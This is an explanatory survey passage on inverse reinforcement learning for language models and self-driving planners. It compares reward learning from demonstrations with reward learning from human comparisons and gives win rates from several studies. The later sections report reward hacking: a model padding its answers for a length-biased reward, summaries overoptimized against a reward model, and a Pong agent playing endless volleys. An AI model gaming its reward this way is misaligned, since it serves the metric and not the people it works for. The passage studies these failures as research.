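Practice improved accuracy less in language models than it does in robots. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that a language model can't take back a token, so it can't learn to undo a mistake the way a robot learns to retry a grasp. This applies less to newer models that reason at length before answering, since they can correct an error later in the text.

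### Rewards from demonstrations without human judges

A direct way to get a reward from example answers is to train a classifier to distinguish them from the model's own answers. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, found that because their examples came from GPT-4, such a classifier could learn to recognize GPT-4's phrasing rather than the quality of its answers. They instead fine-tuned a model on the examples and trained the classifier to distinguish its answers before fine-tuning from its answers afterward. Both sets come from nearly the same model, so the differences between them are more likely to reflect what the examples taught.

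The reward learned by IRL was used to pick the best of many answers, which GPT-4 then compared with the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers. On helpfulness, the chosen answers won 93% of the time and lost 3%. Most of that gain may come from having many answers to choose from, because answers picked with a reward model trained on preference data won 94% of the time. When the two rewards were compared directly, IRL won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness, but won 42% and lost 23% on harmlessness. The demonstrations therefore produced about as good a reward as the comparisons did, although GPT-4 may have favored answers that resembled its own.

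*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IRL. Its method extracts a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model and uses reinforcement learning to improve that model.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) combined demonstrations with comparisons. One language model both answers questions and acts as a critic, trying to pick out the expert's answer from a pair. It earns a reward for its answer when the critic mistakes that answer for the expert's. In an earlier version, the critic judged one answer at a time, but once the answers became good, it could only guess and training became unstable. Showing the critic both answers and letting it declare a tie fixed this. Compared with strong methods that also had no automatic check, accuracy was 13.7 percentage points higher on an arithmetic puzzle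 and 8.2 points higher on harder mathematics. The share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the expert's was 19.1 points higher. On the puzzle, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with an automatic check.

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, returned to rewards that a person can read. Their classifier uses only eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. During training, they regularly refit the classifier to the model's latest answers. They used 4,000 example answers, which GPT-5.1 wrote for adults or children, to train a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

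| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| IRL only | 72.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximizing helpfulness and harmlessness ratings | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then learning to prefer the examples to the model's own answers | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then IRL | 85.8% |

IRL worked best as an addition to fine-tuning. Learning how much each feature mattered also did better than maximizing the ratings, except on a second model, Gemma 3, where fine-tuning followed by IRL reached 61.8% and maximizing the ratings reached 75.9%. Despite the paper's title, all the demonstrations came from language models. These studies show that IRL can produce better results from a set of example answers than fine-tuning alone, but they used fairly small models and don't show that it would improve a leading commercial one.

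### Ratings and takeovers in driving

Like Aurora, Waymo uses human judgments in developing self-driving vehicles. For each scene, its dataset *WOD-E2E* (2025) includes three reference trajectories that human raters scored from 0 to 10. A planner gets the score of the best-rated trajectory that it stays close to, and a lower score if it strays. This rewards a planner for any of several good choices, whereas measuring the distance to one recorded path would penalize all but one of them. However, the score is for evaluating planners, so the dataset isn't evidence that a car has learned from the ratings.

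*Improving While Deployed* (2026) does use human judgments for training. Its model scores candidate trajectories, as Motional's planners do, and learns to give lower scores to driving that led to a human takeover within six seconds. It also learns to imitate normal driving and the human's driving after a takeover. The researchers avoided comparing the human's path with the car's planned path because the car never completed its plan, so the outcome was unknown.

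### Which weaknesses IRL shares

Comparisons take a lot of labor, and Sun and van der Schaar add that they can be noisy and that private data can't always be sent to outside judges. IRL avoids most of this labor when demonstrations already exist as a by-product of ordinary work, such as customer service conversations. The advantage may disappear if a developer has to hire experts to write the demonstrations.

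Judges can also be wrong. Stiennon and colleagues write that labelers in an earlier project had approved of summaries that the researchers considered poor. They trained their own labelers closely, and those labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. But the reward model was still biased toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the new version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. *B-Pref* (2021) warns more generally that ignoring a judge's biases can lead to a poor estimate of what the judge prefers.

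IRL has a similar problem when it learns from doctors who overprescribe or users who scroll for longer than they would like. However, training doesn't add mistakes to a set of demonstrations. With comparisons, the system searches for whatever judges approve of. If judges prefer confident false answers because they have no time to check them, the system will learn to write more such answers.

Learned rewards of both kinds can fail when a system optimizes them too hard. As Stiennon and colleagues let their model drift further from the imitation model, people liked its summaries more at first, then less, even as the reward model scored them higher. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless volleys.

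The same thing happened with IRL when Wiliński and colleagues stopped refitting their reward after fine-tuning. The reward gave longer answers higher scores, and the average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The win rate was 58.1%, well below that of fine-tuning alone. With regular refitting, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

Refitting the reward takes less human work with IRL, because it reuses the original demonstrations and compares them with the system's new outputs. Preference learning needs people to judge those outputs. But an adversarial reward becomes nearly flat once the outputs match the demonstrations, while people can still judge which of two outputs is better.
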